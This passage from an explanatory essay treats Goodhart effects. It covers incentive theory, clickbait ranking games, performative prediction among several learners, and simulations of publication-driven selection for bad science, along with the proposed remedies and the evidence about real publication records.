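Suppose two labs can each spend the year on one thorough paper, worth 10, or split the work into three thin papers, worth 6 in total. A funder gives a bonus of 10 to the lab with more papers, and divides it equally if they tie. The table shows one lab's payoff, which is the worth of its own research plus its bonus.

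| This lab's choice | Other lab is thorough | Other lab splits |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 15 | 10 |
| Splits | 16 | 11 |

A lab gets 1 more by splitting, whatever the other lab does, so at equilibrium both split. Each ends up with 11 instead of the 15 it would have had if neither had split, and their combined research is worth 12 instead of 20. A lab that splits gives up 4 of research to gain half the bonus, so a bonus below 8 would have done no damage.

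The size of the prize limits the damage in this contest, so more competitors need not make it worse. If ten labs compete for the same bonus of 10, only two split at equilibrium. Each gets 5, which is more than the 4 it gave up, but if a third lab split, each share would fall to 3.33. The total loss is 8, the same as with two labs. If the funder raises the bonus to 50 to keep pace with the number of labs, all ten split and the loss is 40.

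### Paying for what can be measured

A funder that knows all this could offer a smaller bonus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard analysis of how much smaller the bonus should be. It models an employer that wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them.

Start with one task. The worker chooses an effort t at a personal cost C(t), which brings the employer a benefit B(t). The employer sees only t plus random noise, and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured output. The fixed sum just divides the gains between them, so the best α is the one that maximizes their joint surplus,

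B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The last term accounts for the uncertainty that a noisy measure adds to the worker's pay, and it grows with the noise variance σ² and the worker's risk aversion r.

Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, and t units cost the worker t²/2. The worker then chooses t = α, because at that point one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Substituting this into the surplus gives α − α²/2 − rσ²α²/2, which is largest at

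α = 1 / (1 + rσ²).

With an exact measure, the worker should receive the full value of each unit. The bonus should be half that value if rσ² is 1, and a fifth of it if rσ² is 4.

Unmeasured features give a different reason for weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. Teachers do some of both even without a bonus. The best bonus is then

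α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value of an extra unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit of effort on thinking. The C terms describe the curvature of the teacher's cost function, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of thinking effort that each extra unit of test effort displaces.

Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, B₁ is 1, and each extra unit of test effort displaces half a unit of thinking effort. The formula reduces to α = 1 − B₂/2. An employer that raises the bonus gains test effort worth 1 per unit and loses thinking effort worth B₂/2, so it should pay only for the difference. If thinking is worth 1 per unit, the bonus should be 0.5. If thinking is worth 2, there should be no bonus, and if it is worth 3, the employer should ideally penalize high scores. Reducing the noise in the test would change none of these figures. (If the two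 kinds of teaching help each other, the sign reverses, and the bonus should be larger than the test effort alone would justify.)

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a related model by the economist George Baker, in which the measure tracks the worker's real contribution imperfectly, so the worker misdirects effort. The best incentives are then weaker than standard theory suggests, even if the worker does not mind risk.

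A small example shows why. A researcher can do real research, which is worth 1 per unit and adds 1 to a score, or padding, which is worth nothing and adds k. Each activity costs half the square of the effort spent on it. If the employer pays b per point, the researcher does b units of research and kb units of padding, and the joint surplus is b − b²/2 − k²b²/2. The best bonus is

b = 1 / (1 + k²).

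The best bonus is 1 when padding is impossible, 0.5 when padding raises the score as easily as research does, and 0.1 when padding is three times as effective. The surplus also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.05, so choosing the bonus well limits the damage but does not restore what a good proxy would have achieved. The formula has the same form as the one for noise, with k² in place of rσ². Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that, with suitable costs, wasteful manipulation of a measure reduces the optimal strength of incentives exactly as random error does.

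Their best-known result is that the best bonus can be zero. They consider a contractor who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely. The contractor is willing to work a certain amount without a bonus and doesn't mind how that time is divided. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then moves all of the contractor's attention to speed, so the owner does best with a fixed price.

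This all-or-nothing response comes from assuming that hours spent on the two tasks are perfect substitutes. In the teaching example, where they are only partial substitutes, a small bonus causes a small shift and is often worth paying. The more robust conclusion is that the right incentive for a measured task depends on what the worker would otherwise be doing, not only on the quality of the measure.

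Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that employers act this way. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Other explanations are possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that one reason home renovation contracts lack deadline bonuses is that owners often change the design partway through.

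The model also implies that employers should separate jobs, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the remaining tasks with weak ones. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A school could assign test preparation to one teacher and discussion to another, but the number of papers and their significance depend on the same work, so they can't be assigned to different researchers. Oliver Braganza later used the multitasking model in a simulation of competition over proxies in which no employer chooses the incentives.

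### Several employers, one worker

Weak incentives protect unmeasured features only if someone controls all of the worker's incentives. Economists call it *common agency* when several employers, or principals, each reward the same agent. A scientist may answer to a university that counts papers, a funder that counts patents and a journal that counts citations.

To extend the teaching example, suppose a teacher gives math and reading lessons, and one foundation pays a bonus for math scores while another pays one for reading scores. Both foundations also care about curiosity, which neither can measure, and each values a unit of it at 1.5. As before, a unit of test effort is worth 1 to the foundation that pays for it and displaces half a unit of curiosity in the same lesson.

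A single employer with both foundations' interests would value curiosity at 3 per unit. Each unit of test effort would bring it 1 but displace curiosity worth 1.5, so it would pay no bonus. Each foundation, however, counts only its own loss of 0.75, so it pays a bonus of 0.25. If the teacher's costs are quadratic, test effort rises by a third of a unit in each lesson and curiosity falls by a sixth of a unit. The added test effort is worth 0.33 and the lost curiosity 0.5, so the bonuses harm the foundations' joint interests on net, even before counting the teacher's extra work.

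The problem gets worse as the same total interest in curiosity is spread over more foundations. With ten foundations, ten kinds of lesson and a total value of 3 per unit of curiosity, each foundation would count a loss of only 0.15 and pay a bonus of 0.85. Each follows the multitasking advice correctly from its own point of view. Adding foundations increases the damage, unlike adding labs to the contest for a fixed prize, because each new foundation brings its own money.

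A foundation can't solve this on its own by refusing to pay a bonus. If the teacher treats all kinds of effort as perfect substitutes, a foundation that offers no bonus gets no effort, because the teacher puts it all into the lessons that earn one. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a similar problem, in which a salesperson could also sell competing products on commission. They argue that the employer should forbid the outside work, especially when the employer's own tasks are hard to measure. An employer can put that in a contract, but a foundation usually can't forbid a school to accept other grants.

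### Competing for one ranking

On a content platform, creators do not negotiate a bonus. They compete for recommendations, so how much a creator needs to do depends on what the others do. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyze a game in which each creator makes one piece of content and chooses both its quality, q, and its level of gaming tricks, g, such as a sensational headline. In their main example,

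engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

user's utility = q − g/t + a.

The cost of gaming is γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so tricks raise engagement at a lower cost than quality does. A user has tolerance t for tricks and gets utility a from content that took no effort. Users refuse content that gives them negative utility, and the platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement among those the user would accept. The creator of that piece earns 1, and all creators pay their costs whether or not the platform shows their work.

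If a creator's choice were predictable, a rival could beat it with content that gets slightly more engagement. So at equilibrium the creators randomize, sometimes putting few resources into their content and sometimes many.

Quality and clickbait rise together, so the best content on the platform also has the most clickbait. A creator who wants more engagement turns to tricks first because they take less effort than quality. But too many tricks would annoy users enough that they refuse the content, so the creator adds just enough quality to keep them. With t = 1 and a = 1, a gaming level of 1.2 needs a quality of 0.2, and a gaming level of 1.6 needs a quality of 0.6.

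Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality rises with gaming when all users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort. If tolerances differ, quality still rises with gaming among the pieces aimed at any one group, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

The result depends on users being able to judge a piece's quality before they consume it. The paper acknowledges that real users can't always do this, and clickbait works largely because they can't. If users could neither see quality in advance nor punish the creator afterwards, creators would have no reason to add quality to make up for their tricks.

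### Why costlier tricks can mean lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues show that when all users are equally tolerant of clickbait tricks, making the tricks harder to use lowers the average quality of what people consume. Keeping the ranking formula secret, a natural remedy for clickbait, is one way of making them harder to use.

With two creators, and again t = 1 and a = 1, a creator that spends x at equilibrium wins with probability x, so its spending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The bigger spender wins, and spends 2/3 on average. If gaming is free, all of the winner's spending goes into quality. If γ is 0.5, a creator spends its first 0.5 on gaming alone. After that, each unit of quality costs 1.5, because a creator adds quality only to make room for another unit of gaming. The table gives the results for several costs of gaming.

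| Cost of gaming (γ) | Average quality consumed | Average user utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Immorlica and colleagues suggest on this basis that platforms may raise quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would then spend less effort learning to game them. But in this example, users are worse off when gaming takes little effort. Quality goes up, but creators use it all to make users tolerate more tricks. When gaming takes more effort, more of the winning content is low in both quality and tricks, and users like the winning content slightly better. The theorem about quality is correct, but quality here means only one kind of effort, so a platform that raised it this way would be optimizing another proxy.

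### When ranking by engagement does worse than simpler rules

Immorlica and colleagues compare ranking by engagement with ranking by quality and with random selection from the content that a user would accept. In the example above, random selection leads creators to make no effort of either kind, so users get a utility of 1, far more than any utility in the table. Ranking by quality gives an average quality of 0.67 and a utility of 1.67.

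They prove that random selection is better for users than ranking by engagement whenever all users have the same tolerance and effortless content has positive value to them. If that value is zero or negative, both rules leave users with zero utility. With two levels of tolerance, either rule can be better for users. In the instances they construct, ranking by engagement does better when the two levels are fairly close and worse when they are far apart.

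For any fixed set of content, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, and this remains true at equilibrium if all users are alike. But Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with many groups of users, free gaming and two creators in which ranking by quality produces more engagement. The groups differ so much in tolerance that a creator has to choose one to aim at. With N groups, a creator can expect to win only about one user in N, so it has little reason to invest in quality. Average quality is at most 1/N under ranking by engagement, compared with 2/3 under ranking by quality.

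This is an unusual kind of Goodhart effect, because optimizing the proxy lowers the proxy itself. The platform's ranking is optimal for the content it has, but it also determines what creators will make. Ranking by quality is an idealized alternative, because the platform can't observe quality directly, which is why it uses engagement. In practice, it could at best rank by a noisy estimate of quality from occasional user surveys.

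Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between quality and gaming in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users had rated tweets from their personalized and chronological feeds. They measured gaming by the anger that readers perceived in a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favorites. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalized feeds and 0.09 in the chronological feeds. Among non-political tweets in the chronological feeds, it was essentially zero.

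These correlations are weak, which the paper attributes partly to participants using the anger scale differently. A bigger problem is that favorites are themselves a form of engagement. If angry tweets attract favorites because they are angry, the correlation would be positive even if none of them were good, so the data are consistent with the model but hardly test it.

### Learners that change one another's data

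The creators in this game know everyone's payoffs and immediately play the equilibrium. Most firms instead retrain their models on recent data, which their own earlier decisions helped produce. When a traffic app forecasts a jam, it sends drivers elsewhere, and the jam may not happen. Machine learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A different model might still perform better, because using it could produce more favorable data.

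*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several learners, each of which affects the others' data. Its examples include navigation apps, ride-share platforms that forecast demand, and universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admission rules at once.

Suppose two news sites send alerts to overlapping readers, who open fewer of them as they get tired. If the first site sends x₁ alerts a day and the second sends x₂, each of the first site's alerts gets

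10 − 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂

opens, and the second site's formula is the mirror image. A site earns 1 per open, and sending x alerts costs it x²/2. Each week it takes last week's opens per alert as given. The proxy is therefore the profit it would make if readers did not react, and the best choice by that proxy is to send as many alerts as there were opens per alert.

If each site starts with 4 alerts, it gets 7 opens per alert and so sends 7 alerts the next week. This tires readers, and opens per alert fall to 4.75. The number of alerts each site sends then goes to 4.75, 6.44 and 5.17, and settles at about 5.7. This is the performatively stable point, where each site earns about 16.3.

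A site that understood its own effect on readers would send fewer alerts. If both sites understood this, they would reach the Nash equilibrium at about 4.4 alerts each, where each earns about 19.8. If they also accounted for their effects on each other, each would send 4 alerts and earn 20. So most of the distortion comes from each site's ignorance of its own influence, and very little from the conflict between them. That division depends on the numbers chosen here. Narang and colleagues say it is an open question how stable points and Nash equilibria generally compare with the best joint outcome.

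Adding a third site with the same effect on the others keeps the alert counts from ever settling. If all three send x alerts, each alert gets 10 − x opens. Starting from 4 alerts each, they send 6 the next week, then 4, then 6, and so on. A stable point still exists at 5 alerts each, but retraining does not lead there. Any two of these sites would have settled, without any change to how each one behaves.

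Narang and colleagues give a condition under which this can't happen. For each learner, they multiply how strongly the data respond to everyone's decisions by how strongly the learner's loss responds to the data, then divide by how sharply that loss curves around the learner's best choice. ρ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these ratios. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.79 for two sites and 1.06 for three.

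The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some systems with ρ above 1 will settle anyway. It still shows how the number of learners matters. If each has a ratio of 0.3, the guarantee covers eleven learners but not twelve.

Learners can also aim for the Nash equilibrium by estimating how their own decisions affect their data. In one of the methods Narang and colleagues propose, the learners vary their decisions at random and observe what changes. The method works only for games with a particular mathematical structure, and Narang and colleagues describe their conditions for that structure as quite restrictive. The method also assumes that the learners can see one another's decisions.

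More recent work tries to relax these conditions. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) considers data that may respond to decisions in arbitrary ways. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a stability result for a single learner that updates as data arrive, then extends it to several learners with essentially the same proof.

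### From settling to chaos

If each of the three news sites had moved only halfway toward its new target, they would all have landed on 5 alerts in the first week. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study how cautious learners need to be. In their model, several forecasters predict the same outcome from the same indicators, and every forecast pushes the outcome the other way, as a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road. Forecaster i has influence λᵢ, and L is the sum of these influences. They suggest thinking of the forecasters as hedge funds, with λᵢ as a fund's capital.

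Each forecaster repeatedly adjusts the weights it gives to the indicators, and its learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment. Piliouras and Yu prove that the stable point in this model has the smallest total error. Unlike the equilibrium of the clickbait game, this point does no damage, and any distortion comes from failing to reach it.

They prove that, for any given group of forecasters, the weights converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough and some technical conditions hold. They also prove that if the forecasters share a fixed learning rate, however small, there is a level of total influence above which the system can behave chaotically, so that two nearly identical starting points can lead to very different paths.

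Their simulation uses two indicators, and at the stable point the first has a weight of 0.7. If all the forecasters start with the same weights, then near the stable point each update multiplies the remaining error by

1 − 4.2η(1 + L).

Suppose η is 0.05 and each forecaster has an influence of 1. With eight forecasters the multiplier is −0.89, so they overshoot every time but by less and less. With nine it is −1.1, so small errors grow. The total correction becomes too large because the forecasters all see the same error and each corrects it as if the others would do nothing.

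Piliouras and Yu observe chaos at a total influence of 14. Their equation gives successive weights of 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 from a starting weight of 0.2, with no repeating pattern. The prediction error also fluctuates chaotically, and the chaos persists when the forecasters learn only from noisy samples.

Only the total influence L appears in the multiplier, so fourteen forecasters with an influence of 1 follow exactly the same path as one forecaster with an influence of 14. This equivalence between many weak optimizers and one strong one requires the forecasters to start from the same weights, learn at the same rate and update at the same moment. The proof of chaos also relies on the common starting point and learning rate, so it leaves open what happens when these differ. It shows that chaotic paths exist, but not that most starting points lead to one. The convergence result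 is more general, since it allows different starting points and learning rates.

The safe learning rate depends on how many other forecasters there are, just as the safe cap on each push in Manheim's threshold model depends on the number of other optimizers. In this example, the rate has to stay below about 0.48/(1 + L), which is less than 0.005 for a hundred forecasters.

### How far can one firm steer a population?

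In these models, a learner's influence is an assumption. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure it. For each action a firm could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm, one estimates how much each person's data would change and averages over the population. The firm's *performative power* is the largest of these averages.

Suppose a video platform has three possible new rankings, which would change people's daily watch time by an average of 2, 5 and 12 minutes. Its performative power over watch time is the largest of these, 12 minutes. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so a ranking that made half the viewers watch 12 minutes more and the other half 12 minutes less would also score 12. It therefore doesn't show whether people would be better or worse off.

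Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain from *steering*, which means pushing people toward behavior that is easier to predict or more profitable. They distinguish steering from *learning*, which means fitting a model to the data as they are. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from existing data, much as a small seller in a competitive market has to accept the going price.

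Investigators can estimate a minimum value for this power without knowing the firm's objectives or even defining its market. For example, they can use existing studies of how much more people click on an item when a site displays it higher. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that investigators can use the measure both to judge in advance whether a platform could cause a specific change and to assess the effect of something it has already done.

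Hardt and colleagues also examine competition in a model where people adapt to a firm's predictions to get a better result, as loan applicants might. A monopoly can have a lot of power because people will accept any burden up to the full value of the service. Its power is greatest when it can tailor its decisions to individuals, and falls when people have other options. With just two firms offering perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero.

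In the clickbait game, competition has the opposite effect, leading creators to use up nearly all the value that users might have enjoyed. Competition helps people when it is for the goal itself, but it can hurt them when it is for a proxy. Loan applicants can go to whichever firm treats them better, so firms have to offer what applicants want. On the content platform, the ranking rewards engagement, and a user's only protection is to refuse content that is worse than nothing.

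Firms that each have low power can also have high power together. If one of two identical lenders tightens its rules, applicants can go to the other, but if both do so at once, applicants have nowhere else to go. Similarly, the nine forecasters can destabilize the system together even though each has an influence of only 1. A single forecaster with the same learning rate would need an influence of about 8.5 to do so.

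## What do simulations of scientists competing on publication counts show?

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates a scientific field in which nobody responds to incentives, unlike the optimizers in game theory, who do so by calculation or by learning. The labs never cheat and never change their methods. But labs that publish more are more likely to train the founders of new labs, who keep the methods they learned. Methods that produce many papers therefore spread, even if nobody prefers them. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to giraffes' necks, which grew longer because long-necked giraffes had more offspring, without any giraffe stretching its neck.

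The proxy is again the publication record, the goal is reliable research, and the optimizer is the selection process.

### The simulation, step by step

This is an agent-based model, a simulation that gives many agents simple rules and observes what the population does. It has 100 labs with three traits each. *Power*, W, is a lab's chance of detecting a true effect, counting its whole research process and not just its statistical test. *Effort*, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for careful methods. The *replication rate*, r, is the share of its studies that repeat published work. At each time step, the program does the following:

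1. Each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful labs start fewer.
2. With probability r, the study repeats a published finding. Otherwise it tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10 percent chance of being true.
3. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a false one with probability α.
4. The lab publishes all its replications and all its positive new results, but no negative new results. A new result earns 1 and a replication 0.5.
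5. The program draws ten labs at random, and the oldest of them dies.
6. It draws ten again, and the one with the highest total earnings founds a new lab, which inherits its traits. Each trait that can evolve has a 1 percent chance of changing slightly.

The false positive rate depends on power and effort:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

A lab could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then accept every false hypothesis too. A lab needs to put in effort to have both high power and few false positives.

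All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5 percent. Smaldino and McElreath ran each setting 50 times, for a million time steps each, and averaged the results. One lab in a hundred dies at each step, so the average lab lives for 100 steps.

### What evolves without replication

In the first runs, effort was fixed at 75 while power could evolve. Both power and the false positive rate rose to 1, so labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. Since only 10 percent of the hypotheses were true, 90 percent of the papers were false. Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic, because no lab could get away with such methods.

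They then held power at 0.8, as if institutions enforced it, and let effort evolve. Effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. The table applies their formulas to one lab over an average lifetime, at the starting effort, a lower effort and the minimum effort.

| Effort | False positive rate | True papers | False papers | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
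| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The number of true papers also rises, because careless labs test more hypotheses and, in the model, have the same statistical power as careful ones. Lowering effort from 75 to 1 therefore does net harm only if a false paper does more than about 5 percent as much harm as a true one does good.

Selection for lower effort is very weak at first. A lab that lowers its effort from 75 to 74 publishes about 0.6 percent more, or one extra paper every twenty lifetimes. Lowering effort from 10 to 9 brings 6.6 percent more papers, or about 1.7 extra papers per lifetime, so the decline in effort speeds up.

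Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, reproduced the result and plotted individual runs. In many of them, the false positive rate rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to 67 percent. Averaging the runs hides this jump because it comes at a different time in each. Only 0.2 percent of their runs avoided the jump.

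Choosing the best of ten labs applies little optimization pressure, but the program does it a million times, and each choice builds on the earlier ones. The number of steps is also a reason to be careful about applying the model to real science, because if a lab lasts 30 years, a million steps is 300,000 years. The speed of selection depends on how often methods change, a rate Smaldino and McElreath had to make up, and they expect selection to be faster if labs deliberately copy successful ones. The simulation shows the direction of selection but not how far it has gone in any real field.

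The outcome may be similar when labs do respond to incentives. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, research groups in a model by Higginson and Munafò do best for themselves by running small studies with only 10 to 40 percent power.

### Why replication does not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication under conditions that strongly favored it. A lab gained 0.1 if another lab confirmed its finding and lost 100, more than most labs earn in a lifetime, if the finding failed to replicate. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when 25 or 50 percent of all studies were replications.

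To find out why, they compared careful labs (effort of 75) with careless labs (effort of 15), without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs could earn more on average. But the highest earners were careless labs that had by luck not been caught, and each new lab's parent is the highest earner out of ten. A harsher penalty would probably change little, since a lab that has lost 100 already earns too little to be chosen as a parent.

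The model may also understate what replication can do because its literature is so large. Labs randomly choose which findings to replicate from the most recent results, up to a million of them. A hundred labs can publish at most 100 results per step, so a full literature goes back at least 10,000 steps, or 100 lab lifetimes. About 99 percent or more of those findings come from labs that no longer exist and can't be penalized. Smaldino and McElreath justify the million-result limit partly by noting that 90 percent of replications in psychology target work less than ten years old, which would suggest a far smaller literature. With a smaller one, penalties would reach more labs.

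### The coding error

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and looked at the original code only afterwards. Smaldino and McElreath joined the project later to discuss the results. Four of the five figures of simulation results matched the originals. The other figure, which did not match, shows runs in which effort evolves together with a replication rate that starts at 1 percent.

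In the 2016 version of that figure, the replication rate rose to about 8 percent. In the new version, it rises to nearly 100 percent after about 730,000 steps and then falls again. The original program used the starting rate of 1 percent whenever a lab chose what to study, regardless of the rate the lab had inherited. The inherited rate changed at random without affecting anything, and it drifted upward only because it could not go below zero.

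The payoffs explain the surge. At the starting effort, only 12.5 percent of new hypotheses give a positive result, so testing one earns 0.125 on average, while a replication always earns 0.5. Ignoring penalties and the small bonus for confirmed findings, new hypotheses become the better choice only when more than half of them are positive, which requires an effort below about 3.6. Until then, selection favors labs that run many quick replications, since journals in the model publish a replication whatever its result. Kohrt and colleagues point out that these replications cause the initial fall in effort.

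Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in *Correction to: ‘The natural selection of bad science’* (2023) and wrote that their conclusions still hold, because effort and false positives end up at the same values as before. Kohrt and colleagues had to run the simulation beyond a million steps to see this, however. The error should not affect the runs with 25 and 50 percent replication, because every lab in them kept its starting rate.

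This seems right about where the system ends up, but the corrected version, unlike the original, also shows that rewarding replication creates another proxy. For a long time, almost all the work in the field is careless replication.

### When care pays off in publications

In all these runs, effort does nothing for a lab's publication count. It takes time, and it removes false positives that the lab could have published. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this one assumption by letting effort also help a lab choose its hypotheses, for example by developing theory or reading widely. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

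(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e,

where b₀ is the chance at the minimum effort and b₁ is the limit it approaches as effort grows.

In simulations without replication, effort collapsed when every hypothesis had a 1 percent chance of being true, as in the original model, and also when every hypothesis had a 25 percent chance. But when labs could raise the chance from 1 toward 25 percent by working harder, effort rose, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate that the methods allowed. Good hypotheses therefore protect a field only if finding them takes effort, because careless labs then pick worse hypotheses and get fewer positive results.

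The next table uses their equations, again without replication. It assumes that methods detect every true effect and that enough effort can reduce the false positive rate to 1 percent.

| Effort | Chance that a hypothesis is true | Papers per time step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 1.25 | 6% | 0.10 | 44% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.14 | 12% |
| 9 | 22% | 0.19 | 4% |
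| 50 | 25% | 0.17 | 3% |

A field that starts at an effort of 2 climbs to about 9, because each small increase in effort brings more papers. A field that starts below about 1.25 falls to 1. Stewart and Plotkin find two stable outcomes of this kind for many settings, and often far more starting points lead to the better, high-effort one. That outcome is stable only if labs have decent methods. If b₁ is 25 percent, for example, labs must be able to get their false positive rate down to about 8 percent.

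The careful labs survive only because new labs differ little from their parents, so none of them skips the intermediate levels of effort, where labs publish less. At the minimum effort, labs declare every hypothesis true and publish at the highest possible rate, about five times the rate at an effort of 9. A lab that switched to these methods all at once would outcompete its neighbors, at least without penalties for failed replications.

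This gives replication a role it lacked in the 2016 model. In one of Stewart and Plotkin's settings, effort collapsed without replication but rose when a tenth of all studies were replications. But somebody has to require replication, because labs free to choose mostly stop replicating. Stewart and Plotkin also warn that the bad outcome remains stable in every field.

Smaldino and McElreath wrote that, without change, existing incentives would *necessarily* degrade scientific practice. That is too strong, because the result depends on whether careful work reduces or increases the number of papers a lab publishes. This effect probably differs between fields, and neither model estimates it for any of them.

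### When reviewers adapt too

Two stable outcomes can also arise when the people applying the metric change their behavior. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, and reviewers who choose between careful assessment and quick judgments based on surface signs of quality. Each group shifts toward whichever practice is currently more rewarding. Quick reviewing makes it more rewarding to write for acceptance, and the resulting surge in papers makes quick reviewing more attractive.

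Suppose authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than 40 percent of reviews are quick, and reviewers do better by reviewing quickly once more than 60 percent of authors write for acceptance. Both practices die out if both shares start at 20 percent and take over if both start at 80 percent. Once they have taken over, a lone author or reviewer who switches back does worse. If 80 percent of authors write for acceptance but only 20 percent of reviews are quick, the outcome depends on which group adapts faster.

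Automated writing tools that make acceptable papers easier to produce would lower the first threshold, so a smaller share of quick reviews would be enough to change authors' behavior. Temporary support for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect if it pushes the field back past the tipping point. Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers and don't claim to forecast outcomes at any actual conference.

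### Funding and audits

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked whether journals and funders could help while hiring still rewards publication counts, since changing hiring and promotion would be slow. In their version of the model, how fast a lab can do studies depends on its funding instead of its effort. Each study costs one unit of money, and at each step ten labs apply for a grant and one gets it.

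When the grant went to the applicant with the most papers, false discoveries kept increasing. Giving it to a random applicant slowed the increase, but the outcome was just as bad. A lottery doesn't favor careful labs over careless ones, so it can't counteract the pressure to publish that comes from hiring. Giving the grant to the applicant with the lowest false positive rate worked well, unless grants were so large that a lab with one early success could outpublish everyone else.

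Funders would not have to be so strict. Reserving about 20 percent of grants for the most rigorous labs helped, and so did a lottery that excluded only the worst labs. Excluding labs with false positive rates of at least 30 percent often reduced the share of false findings in the literature by 60 percent, compared with a pure lottery.

Reforms at journals did much less by themselves. Publishing negative results helped only if journals treated them almost exactly like positive ones. By the model's formulas, even if journals accept 90 percent of negative results, a lab with a 100 percent false positive rate still publishes about 9 percent more than one with a 5 percent rate. Peer review had to be nearly perfect to improve the labs' methods. Very good peer review kept errors out of print but left those methods as bad as before, so the published literature would give a misleading picture of how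 research was being done.

Selection rescues the field here because part of the process responds to rigor itself. But this assumes that funders can observe rigor, which Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. The lottery with a threshold relies less on this assumption, since a funder only has to recognize very bad methods. Smaldino and colleagues also note that restoring the original link between effort and output would probably make their reforms less effective.

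Barnett and colleagues tested random audits in the 2016 model, without replication. Auditors examined one lab at a time and removed it if its false positive rate was among the worst third. Auditing 1.35 percent of papers prevented the collapse in 71 percent of runs, and auditing 1.94 percent prevented it in 95 percent. They estimated that the larger program would cost $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

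In the simulations, auditing 2 percent of papers works even though making half of all studies replications does not. One difference is that audits always target labs that still exist. But the main benefit comes from an assumption that audited labs, the labs that trained them and the labs they trained all respond by raising their effort by 5. Random changes in effort happen only about once every 100 steps and are usually much smaller, so an audit every 50 steps easily outweighs them. As Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, only a trial could show whether real labs would react this way.

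### Do real publication records fit the model?

Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, and it did not improve over that period despite repeated appeals from statisticians. This fits their claim that poor methods persist, but it is not evidence that methods got worse, as they do in the simulation.

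They also cite rising publication counts. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research center in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that such counts can rise without anyone producing more. If 100 researchers write 100 papers a year, the average CV gains two papers a year when each paper has two authors, and six when each has six.

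Leibel examined the records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five broad fields from 1996 to 2024. Newer cohorts appeared on more papers than older ones, but they also worked in much larger teams. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person had stayed level or fallen in every field.

In the simulation, a lab's output rises almost ninefold as effort falls from 75 to 1, but Leibel's data show no comparable increase. Researchers may have found a less harmful way to raise their publication counts, by sharing authorship instead of cutting corners, although teams have also grown for other reasons, such as more complex research and easier communication. Leibel did not measure quality, so methods could still have deteriorated, but longer publication lists are not good evidence that they did.

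## Can people's own commitment to the goal stop the drift toward the proxy?

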